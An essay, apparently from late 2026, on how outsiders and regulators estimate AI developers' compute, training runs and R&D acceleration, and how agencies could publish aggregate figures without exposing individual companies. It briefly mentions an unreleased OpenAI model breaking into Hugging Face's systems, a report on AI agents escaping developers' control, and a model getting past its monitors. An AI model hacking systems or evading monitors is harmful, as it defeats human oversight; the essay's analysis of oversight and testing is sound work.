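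The amount of computing that a given amount of power can support also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in Indiana, uses about 1.1 GW for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 kW each. At that rate, 1.4 GW would supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.25 million at OpenAI's rate. Epoch AI itself concluded in May that Anthropic probably had a million or more.

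Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google and Meta own, but not how the companies divide them among uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. The cloud half includes some use of Google's Gemini models, and the rest includes work unrelated to frontier AI, such as recommending videos. Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI. An official who saw Google's internal allocation would know, but neither California's law nor the EU's requires Google to report it.

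### The training compute of one model

To estimate a model's training compute from the hardware, researchers can use

C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of chips, s is each chip's maximum speed, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves and t is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For example, 200,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach that total in about 72 days. If the run actually took 100 days, the true figure would be about 40 per cent higher.

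Satellite images and building permits can reveal a data centre's size, but not how long a developer used it for one model. Outsiders can more easily work out which chips trained which model at xAI, which keeps most of its chips at two well-documented sites in Memphis, than at OpenAI and Anthropic, which spread their work over several cloud companies.

The largest training run may also be much larger than the largest one publicly known, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute has kept growing 5× a year, the largest run by December 2026 would use about ten times as much, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI said in May that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Public evidence therefore cannot show whether this growth, the best-known trend in AI forecasting, has continued. A few official figures would help more here than for any other input to AI development.

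### Counting models above a threshold

Independent researchers can also estimate how many models will be covered by laws that apply above a compute threshold. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projects the largest training run for each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the compute used for other models will be distributed below the largest run much as it has been since 2010, adjusts for how many models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and samples models from that distribution.

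The central projection was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, the projection was about 10 if progress disappointed and about 80 if investment boomed. The researchers put an 80 per cent interval around each scenario, so the full uncertainty is wider than the range from 10 to 80.

These counts are less sensitive to one bad estimate than a growth rate based on a few record-breaking models is. If Epoch AI's estimate of one model's compute is off by a factor of two, the count changes only if that model is close to the threshold. But if every estimate is too low by a factor of two, the projection puts each count about five months too late.

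A regulator could also get a different number by counting differently. Epoch AI counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The projections also cover only "notable" models. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met Epoch AI's definition of notable. Coverage is better near the frontier, where developers usually announce their models.

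### When disclosures tested the estimates

Outsiders got an unusual chance to check their figures when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. In May, Epoch AI had cited press reports of about $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second, a total only about 1 per cent too high.

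That is impressive, but it mostly shows that the reporting was good. The journalists may have got the numbers from people who had seen Anthropic's accounts, and spending is only one input to an estimate of chips. Still, a forecaster who read the news in May had nearly the right figure five months before the filing.

The filing also showed that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Outsiders had struggled to estimate this split, which forecasters want because it shows how much computing power is available for making better models. They got it through a law that protects investors, and AI safety laws had produced nothing comparable.

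It also lets them estimate a rough upper limit on the size of Anthropic's training runs. If Anthropic spent $6 billion on research computing over six months at $2 per chip-hour, that would have bought 3 billion hours on H100 chips, enough for about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 per cent of maximum speed. If the 5× trend had continued, the industry's largest run would have been about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Anthropic could have done a run of that size, but it would have taken more than half of the six months' research computing. Training in faster 8-bit arithmetic would raise the limit, so the estimate doesn't disprove the trend, though it does rule out much larger runs.

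Researchers can now track AI developers' spending over time. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing 3× a year. Publicly traded companies in the United States must file accounts every quarter, so this series could continue, although Anthropic may not always break down its computing costs the same way.

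Nobody has yet been able to test the chip estimates so directly. OpenAI's power disclosure can't serve as a check, because Epoch AI based its estimate on that disclosure. The closest available check is an older projection by a different group. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of 10 million H100-equivalents would grow by 2.25× a year, which implies about 18 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold and 12 to 16 million were running. The two agree fairly well, but both depend on what chip companies tell their investors, so they could share the same errors.

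### Developers' own disclosures

The outside estimates would be worse if OpenAI had not disclosed its power capacity, so it matters whether companies are becoming more secretive. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change of method. Wan and colleagues explain that the index team began asking companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. In 2025 several important companies submitted nothing, and the researchers had to collect the information on six of the 13 companies themselves.

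The fall in scores after 2024 is therefore partly due to companies cooperating less with the index. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Google lost only 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but its models matter little for forecasting frontier AI. The seven companies in the middle group, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate what a company with a low transparency score does not disclose. xAI tied for last place with 14 points, yet Epoch AI could estimate its computing power more confidently than Google's, because xAI's giant data centre in Memphis is hard to hide. Conversely, a company could score well by describing its policies and data sources in detail while withholding the one number a forecaster needs.

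### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

Satellites cannot measure how fast a company's research is going. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research and their co-authors, warns that developers are gradually handing AI research over to AI agents, with little outside scrutiny. It cites the most extensive independent assessment so far, in which most of the decisive evidence was redacted. It adds that the assessors had planned to verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through.

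For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

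Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

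The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

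METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without the extra help from AI. METR called the 80 per cent estimate very uncertain, and readers can check it less than any other part of the assessment.

A forecaster without confidential access could have got surprisingly close to the main result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the estimates. Anthropic had already published a speedup factor of about 1.7 in its documentation for one of its Haiku models, and newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Over a year, that difference amounts to about two and a half months of progress at the old pace. The difference between the factor for Anthropic's models (1.9) and the factor for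 all developers' models (1.4) amounts to six months.

But Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to defend once internal models are included. The internal models matter more for deciding whether progress has sped up than for estimating exactly how much.

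### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

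The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but was a poor guide for forecasters, because it fits a speed-up of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The public wording would have given him no reason to revise that estimate. Readers would have learned much more from a rounded number, which would not have revealed any research method to a competitor.

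The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold.

People underestimated the acceleration partly because of secrecy, but also because they gave too little weight to the evidence that was public, as did the forecaster who underestimated METR's time horizons. About six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its public documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

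Reports on AI companies' internal work are not always heavily redacted. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. Apart from redactions that the report notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment was instead about what makes research faster, which a rival would want to know. Companies are therefore likely to put up the most resistance to the forecaster's most valuable questions about internal research.

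### Unreleased models

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The story relies largely on insiders, so it does not measure the gap. A forecaster who reads it still does not know whether the best internal model is three months or a year ahead of the public frontier.

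Developers sometimes reveal what their internal systems can do when they announce an achievement. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. That is 52,000 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt in its comparison of cyber abilities. So even a tester with the same model might badly underestimate what its developer can do with it.

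Announcements like this are a biased sample because the company chooses the task and the timing, and shows its unreleased system at its best. Accidents give a different sample. The public learned from the Hugging Face attack that an unreleased OpenAI model could break into another company's systems, though OpenAI had not planned to demonstrate this.

Outsiders are even less able to measure the time between a model's first internal use and its release, because they usually don't know when staff began using it. A steady delay would have little effect on estimates of the growth rate. But Axios reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did that, the public record would show progress levelling off even while their best models kept improving, and a forecaster could mistake a change in release policy for the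 end of a trend.

### How much research AI does

Companies do publish some figures on their use of AI in research. Pistillo and colleagues collected them:

- At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that goes into the company's codebase.
- Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. This means that it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise and approve the result.
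- OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 working days of AI agents' effort for each human working day.

None of these figures can be compared with another company's, because each company chooses its own measure. The share of code is also nearly useless for tracking trends from now on, because it can rise by only another ten points. The 26 per cent figure is more informative, but it is an average and doesn't show how AI's share of the work varies between projects. The average would be 25 per cent if AI led a quarter of the work in each of four research projects, or if it led all the work in one and none in the other three. The second case would be much closer to AI improving itself without people.

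Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an estimate that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. More spending also doesn't mean proportionally more progress, because agents can do a lot of work that produces nothing useful.

Even the companies have trouble measuring this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the case rested on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The data was better by the autumn, but METR and Anthropic researchers were still unsure how to interpret much of it.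 Publishing every redacted page would have given forecasters more evidence to debate and probably led to better estimates, but it would not have settled the question.

### Where officials know more, and where they know less

Officials often know more than outsiders about what unreleased models can do, because AISI and its American counterpart have tested some of them, and the NSA's tests may go further.

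It is doubtful that governments know more than the public about research inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues argue that policymakers are "flying blind" too, because companies disclose this information voluntarily and only occasionally. California may have received a summary of Anthropic's August risk assessment, but a summary need not include the figure of 1.97. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, which would make little sense if legislators already had METR's full evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, probably knows more than any government about how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

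For chips and data centres, public estimates can be better than official ones. Epoch AI publishes the location and power capacity of individual AI data centres, based on satellite images and permits. The EU keeps this kind of detail confidential for sites in Europe. Epoch AI also publishes sooner. On 4 November 2026, it estimated that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips had doubled in the third quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents. The EU's first data-centre totals came out a year and a half after the period they covered, and most eligible sites were missing.

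Outsiders can also compare records from different governments and find discrepancies that no single country's records would show. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips. The gap isn't proof, because countries sometimes classify the same goods differently.

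These methods have limits that a government could overcome. Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's AI computing power, which it assigns to "Other". Its estimates for OpenAI would become much less certain if the company stopped disclosing its power capacity. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the largest training runs have kept growing 5× a year since Grok 4. The EU's AI Office could find out by asking half a dozen developers for one number each, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse.

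## How figures could be released without exposing a company

If the AI Office asked each leading developer for one number, it would still have to decide what to publish. Statistical offices have this problem with any industry that has a few large companies. They use rules called disclosure control to stop readers from working out one company's figures from a published total. In an invented example, these rules sometimes allow a total for frontier AI and sometimes block it.

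### Five developers and one total

Suppose five developers tell an agency how much computing power they have, in millions of H100-equivalents. A has 5, B has 3, C has 1.5, D has 0.4 and E has 0.1. The agency wants to publish the total, which is 10.

The agency has to worry most about B. B can subtract its own 3 from the total and see that the other four have 7 between them, so A has at most 7. That is 40 per cent above A's true figure, so B hasn't learned very much. C can subtract only 1.5, which gives it a looser limit of 8.5.

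Before publishing a total, a statistical office might apply a minimum-respondent rule, which requires enough contributors, often three. It might also apply a dominance rule, which blocks a total if a few companies account for too much of it. If the limit for the two largest companies is 85 per cent, for example, a total would pass this rule if those two accounted for 80 per cent of it.

The p-percent rule is more useful here because it measures how closely B could estimate A. B's upper limit for A is too high by exactly the amount that C, D and E have together. The agency publishes the total only if

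R ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where x₁ is the largest company's figure and R is what remains of the total after subtracting the two largest. If p is 15, the remainder has to be at least 0.75. It is 2, so the total passes. The rule checks only what B can learn about A, but every other pair of companies leaves a bigger margin of error, so it protects each company from any single rival.

Now suppose B has 4.5, C has 0.3, D has 0.15 and E has 0.05. The total is still 10.

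| | B has 3 | B has 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least three companies | Pass (5) | Pass (5) |
| Two largest have at most 85% | Pass (80%) | Fail (95%) |
| Remainder is at least 0.75 | Pass (2) | Fail (0.5) |
| B's upper limit for A | 7 | 5.5 |

With only a minimum-respondent rule, the agency could have published a total that let B calculate an upper limit on A's figure just 10 per cent above the true one. The EU's rule for its data-centre averages, which requires only three sites, has the same weakness.

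An agency also has to check all its published figures in combination. In the earlier case where B has 3, if the agency published both the total of 10 and a subtotal of 2 for the three smallest developers, B could calculate A's figure exactly (10 − 2 − 3 = 5). Disclosing the value of p can also help B estimate A's figure. If B knew that the agency used a p of 15, it would know that the remainder was at least 15 per cent of A's figure, which would lower its upper limit for A from 7 to about 6.1 (7 ÷ 1.15). Statistical offices often keep such settings secret for this reason.

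### When other information weakens the protection

Suppose C sells shares to the public and discloses its 1.5 in the filing. B can now subtract both 3 and 1.5 from the total, which leaves 5.5. That is only 0.5 more than A's figure, the combined amount for D and E, so a total that passed the p-percent rule now fails it. A did nothing to cause this, and the agency can't withdraw the total if it has already published it.

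B might know C's figure even if C never published it, because a developer can also be a rival's supplier. Google, for example, rents many of its chips to other companies. If C rented all its chips from B, the agency would have to treat C's figure as known to B.

Public estimates cause a similar problem. The p-percent rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies, but groups like Epoch AI publish estimates for several developers. If B could estimate C, D and E to within 20 per cent each, it would know that their combined figure was between 1.6 and 2.4. A's figure would then have to be between 4.6 and 5.4, so B would know it to within 8 per cent. A stricter version of the rule counts only the uncertain part of the remainder. In this example, that part is 20 per cent of 2, or 0.4, which is below the required 0.75, so the total fails the test.

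B might learn less from the total than this suggests. If public estimates were equally good for A, B would already have known that A had between 4 and 6 million H100-equivalents, and the total would only have narrowed that range. The agency would have to judge whether B's more precise knowledge harmed A. The grocery chains in the food-stamp case could use better figures on their rivals to decide where to build, but it is less clear what B would do differently if it knew that A had 5 million rather than somewhere between 4 and 6 million.

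### Growth rates, ranges and delay

An agency that can't publish a total has other options. Suppose that a year later A has 13, B has 9, C has 3, D has 0.8 and E has 0.2, for a total of 26.

The agency could withhold the totals and announce only that they had grown 2.6-fold. Forecasters would get the number they most need, and B could not calculate a figure for A from it without knowing one of the totals. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that developers publish "normalised" summaries of how they allocate compute. An index that starts at 100 and rises to 260 contains the same information as the growth rate.

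However, a growth rate is safe only while every total stays secret. Anyone who learned that the first total was 10 could multiply it by 2.6 to get the second total, 26, and B could then subtract its own 9 to find that its rivals had 17 combined. With a long series of growth rates, one known total would be enough to repeat these calculations for every year.

The agency would also need to choose carefully which growth rate to publish. Computing power grew 2.6-fold at A, threefold at B, and twofold at the other three developers, so the median was twofold. That median is hard to trace to one company, but it understates growth in the industry's computing power because the two largest developers are growing fastest.

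Ranges protect companies better but are less useful at first. If the agency reported a total of between 8 and 12 million, B could conclude only that A had at most 9. If the next year's range was 20 to 30 million, the growth factor could be anything from 1.7 (20 ÷ 12) to 3.75 (30 ÷ 8). Ranges become more informative over a longer period. After three years of 2.6-fold annual growth, the total would be about 176 million, and a range of 140 to 210 million would put annual growth between about 2.3 and 3.0. The agency would have to fix its ranges in advance, because if it always centred them on the true figure, readers could find that figure by taking the midpoint.

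Delaying publication is the simplest protection, but AI grows so fast that even a short delay makes a large difference. If a figure grows 2.6-fold a year, it is out of date by a factor of 2.6 after one year and 4.2 after eighteen months (2.6^1.5 ≈ 4.2). If the total of 10 million were published eighteen months late, the true total would by then be about 42 million. Company A would have little to fear from rivals learning roughly how much computing power it had eighteen months earlier, which would be less than a quarter of its current amount.

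Old totals would still show past growth, and a forecaster could project the latest one forward. A forecaster who thought growth was between 2.2-fold and threefold a year would put the current total between 33 and 52 million. The main drawback is that the public would learn about a sudden speedup or slowdown in growth eighteen months late.

Delaying the release of totals would protect nothing if growth rates were published promptly, because readers could multiply the last published total by the growth since then to get the current one.

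### Secure computation and added noise

Two methods from cryptography and computer science often come up in discussions of confidential data. They solve different problems, and if a total for five developers would expose one of them, neither method can make it safe to release and still useful.

Secure multi-party computation lets companies calculate a total without showing anyone their figures. In a simple version, B splits its 3 into five random pieces that add up to 3, such as 41, −60, 8, 25 and −11. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other developers, who do the same with their own figures. Each developer adds up the pieces it has and announces the result, and the five results add up to the total, 10. Real systems choose the random numbers so that each piece is meaningless on its own. Employers in Boston have used this kind of computation to compare men's and women's pay across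 the city without revealing their payrolls.

The method hides the figures that go into the total, but the total can still reveal information about them. B still sees 10 and can subtract its own 3, or its own 4.5 in the case that failed. The developers could solve this by programming the system to check the p-percent rule first and show the total only if it is safe.

Its main advantage is that no agency has to hold the individual figures. Hackers couldn't steal them from the government, and forecasters couldn't request them under FOIA. But officials also couldn't check them, so a developer could enter a false number undetected. And if the developers ran the system, competition lawyers would probably object to rivals exchanging data. The safe harbour that US competition authorities had until 2023 for surveys of health-care providers required at least five contributors, with none accounting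 for more than 25 per cent of any statistic. The example here would not meet that limit, because A accounts for 50 per cent of the total.

Differential privacy protects the result itself by adding random noise. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Its guarantee is that for any two sets of data that differ only in one company's contribution, and for any possible set of results S,

P(result in S with one set) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S with the other)

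where ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 1, one company's figure can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about that company from what the agency publishes.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any company could make. If the agency caps contributions at 5 million and sets ε at 1, the standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 5 million, the cap divided by ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 5 million, or about 7 million, on a true total of 10 million. The published figure would be off by more than 5 million about 37 per cent of the time, and it would be negative about 7 per cent of the time. Someone comparing two years could easily conclude, wrongly, that the industry had shrunk.

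To reduce the standard deviation to 1 million, the agency would have to set ε at about 7. One company's figure could then make a result about 1,200 times as likely, which is very little protection. The cap would also have to rise as developers grew. Publishing every quarter would weaken the guarantee further, because the values of ε add up.

The same noise would hardly matter in a large industry. If 1,000 companies averaged 2 million each, the total would be 2 billion, and noise with a standard deviation of 7 million would be less than half a per cent of it.

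### A precedent from private funds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, already publishes statistics from the confidential filings of a secretive industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told regulators to collect information on hedge funds and other private funds to spot risks to the financial system. Investment advisers above a certain size report their funds' assets, borrowing and other details on Form PF. The law keeps the filings confidential and exempts them from FOIA.

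The SEC's staff publish aggregate figures from the filings in a regular report, *Private Funds Statistics*. They round the figures and mask some of them to keep readers from identifying a fund. Anyone can follow the industry's total assets and borrowing from quarter to quarter without seeing an individual filing. This is stronger evidence than the Commerce Department's chip surveys that a secrecy law can allow regular statistics, because those surveys led to only a single report.

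It also took time. Advisers began filing in 2012, and the SEC published its first statistics in 2015. Biden's order on AI lasted only fifteen months, so the Commerce Department might not have produced a regular series even if it had wanted to.

The SEC can publish totals without exposing a contributor much more easily than an AI agency could, because its totals combine data from thousands of funds. A fund that subtracts its own assets from a total learns almost nothing about any other fund. The SEC can also break the totals down by type of fund and still have enough contributors in most groups. The Federal Reserve has used Form PF data to chart average borrowing by the 15 largest hedge funds, and even that small group has three times as many members as the AI example.

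An AI agency could make its problem a little more like the SEC's by collecting figures from smaller companies. In the case that failed, where B has 4.5, adding 20 companies with 0.05 each would raise the remainder by 1, to 1.5. The new total of 11 would pass the p-percent rule. It would include some companies far from the frontier, but they would account for only about 9 per cent of it. The extra reporting would be a modest burden if each small company had to supply only one number a year.

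Counting models instead of companies would not have the same effect, because the rules have to protect companies from one another, however many models each has. Epoch AI expects dozens of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but if company B trained ten of them, it could subtract all ten of its own figures from a total at once.

### Who would see what

Several proposals would give governments more information about AI developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) sets out what developers should report and to whom. Charnock et al. and Pistillo et al. focus on models that companies use internally. Two broader plans for federal regulation, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) and the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), include reporting among many other duties.

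| Proposal | Government | Outsiders with special access | Public | Public trend data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Everything, with names | Other developers and chosen experts see risks, incidents and safeguards | Nothing new | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Detailed reports | Trusted evaluators | High-level reports, at least every 90 days | Only if the public version keeps the numbers |
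| Pistillo and colleagues | Reports against a common standard | Independent examiners | Whatever companies publish under the standard | Possibly |
| ARI | Quarterly filings | Accredited verifiers | A yearly aggregate report | Yes, if it contains comparable figures |
| House of Representatives | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Licensed verifiers | Model reports and redacted assessments | Little beyond incident counts |

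The plan by Kolt and colleagues would benefit forecasters least, although it asks developers for almost everything forecasters want to know. Developers would tell the government about current and upcoming training runs, including their compute, and about how people use their models. But the plan puts all of this in the one category that only governments may see. Incident reports shared with other developers would describe what happened but omit the model's compute, training methods and data.

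Under the plan, developers that contribute reports would also receive reports from their rivals that the public would not see. These reports, sometimes with names removed, would cover dangerous capabilities, near misses and safeguards. This is meant to reward companies for taking part, and it makes sense for safety, because a developer that learns how a rival's safeguards failed can fix its own. But it weakens the argument that secrecy is always about competition. If a company is willing to tell its rivals about a near miss, it is hard to see why competition should stop an agency from publishing the number of near misses.

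Removing companies' names may not hide their identities well, even among the experts. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers could sometimes identify a developer from the tests it ran. They would give governments the names, so officials could at least build a consistent series of figures for each company.

The proposals on internal models would produce figures that outsiders cannot estimate at all, but the most useful ones might stay private. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish high-level summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or evaluators. They also pick out four disclosures that they think would do the most good at the least cost to companies:

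- what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it has for its internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

Only the last item is clearly a number. Forecasters could learn from the second how far ahead internal models are, which is probably what they most want to know, but describing a difference "broadly" does not measure it. The list leaves out the share of computing that goes to internal models. The authors also considered asking for the length of the tasks that internal models perform, which forecasters could have compared with METR's time horizons, but gave it a lower priority.

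Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, the US testing centre, to set up a task force to write a common standard. They propose that companies plant flaws, such as a hidden weakness in code, and report what share got past both AI monitors and human reviewers. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Companies would also report how long staff take to review and fix problems, how much computing power AI agents can use without approval, and how independently AI works on each type of research task, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full autonomy).

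If every company used the same tests and definitions, these figures could become very good trend data. Anthropic has already published some automation levels. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that similar reporting become mandatory.

An industry average could hide a company where AI leads all the research, just as Anthropic's own average could hide a project where AI does. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. An agency could then state publicly that at least one developer has such a line of research. Readers might guess the company, but the statement would not reveal a method, and forecasters would learn that something important had changed.

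ARI's blueprint, published in August, comes closest to the SEC's arrangement. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, using figures that examiners could audit, and would report major changes within four business days. The government would publish an aggregate report each year. In October ARI proposed a framework with a similar focus. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as giving the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

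The yearly report would be more useful if it gave all four quarterly figures instead of one average. Forecasters could then estimate a growth rate from the first edition instead of waiting for the second. But ARI would apply its rules only to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", those that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Although this keeps the burden off small companies, the agency would have to hide each company's figure in a total of only five.

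### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

Of these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act is already a bill in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with support from both parties. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Much of the bill resembles California's law, but the incident reports and internal-use summaries would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents. As in California, the report would not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

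The incident counts would be better for forecasting than California's, because the bill's definition is wider. Theft of model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. With more events counted, a trend would show up sooner. The Under Secretary would also publish a list of large frontier developers, which the bill defines as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Forecasters could use the list to judge whether incidents had increased only because more companies were reporting, although it would omit smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents.

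The bill would make developers publish a report on each new model, partly in a machine-readable format. That would save researchers a lot of work collecting risk assessments and release dates. But the reports would not have to include training compute, the number of chips or energy use.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety practices at least every six months. They would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought was too broad. Nobody had that power when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. Developers could still redact trade secrets, and evidence on what makes research faster might well count as one. The bill also exempts the assessments and their supporting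 materials from FOIA, so a forecaster could not use a FOIA request to get the full versions.

If the bill became law, it could end some recently begun state reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations, a clause aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. One national count would avoid counting the same incident in several states. But California's series might end after one or two reports, and the wider federal definition would make the California and national figures hard to combine.

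The bill's rules on thresholds could also make publication harder. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. Each increase might exempt some smaller companies, whose figures would help hide those of the larger ones.

Agencies will have to change thresholds at some point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be ready to update thresholds and even replace the measures behind them. ARI wants regulators to move eventually from compute to a definition based on what models can do. An agency can keep a trend comparable across such changes by calculating one year's total under both definitions. If the total was 26 million under the old definition and 24 million under the new one, and the new total reached 60 million a year later, growth was 2.5-fold (60 ÷ 24). Comparing 60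 with 26 would understate it as 2.3-fold.

### Rivals, security and gaming

Developers might object that even a safe total helps their rivals. B could use it to calculate, for the first time, that it had 30 per cent of the industry's computing power. Charnock and colleagues raise a more serious worry about figures on internal use. If companies saw a rival moving much more computing power into automated research, they might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving figures that could intensify the race only to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

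A delayed total would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because no company could tell which rival had changed course or what that rival was doing now. But developers already publish striking claims about how much of their research AI does, and they choose the figures themselves. An industry average probably wouldn't push rivals harder than those claims do.

Some figures raise stronger security concerns than others. Knowing how many chips the whole industry has wouldn't help anyone attack a data centre. A description of how a model got past its monitors could help someone repeat the trick, so an agency should publish the number of such incidents without describing the method. The confidential files are a bigger danger than the published totals. Kolt and colleagues warn that attackers could intercept reports or that recipients could misuse them, and they suggest sending the most dangerous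 details only to the parts of government that need them. Forecasters rarely need those details, so an agency could store the statistics separately from them.

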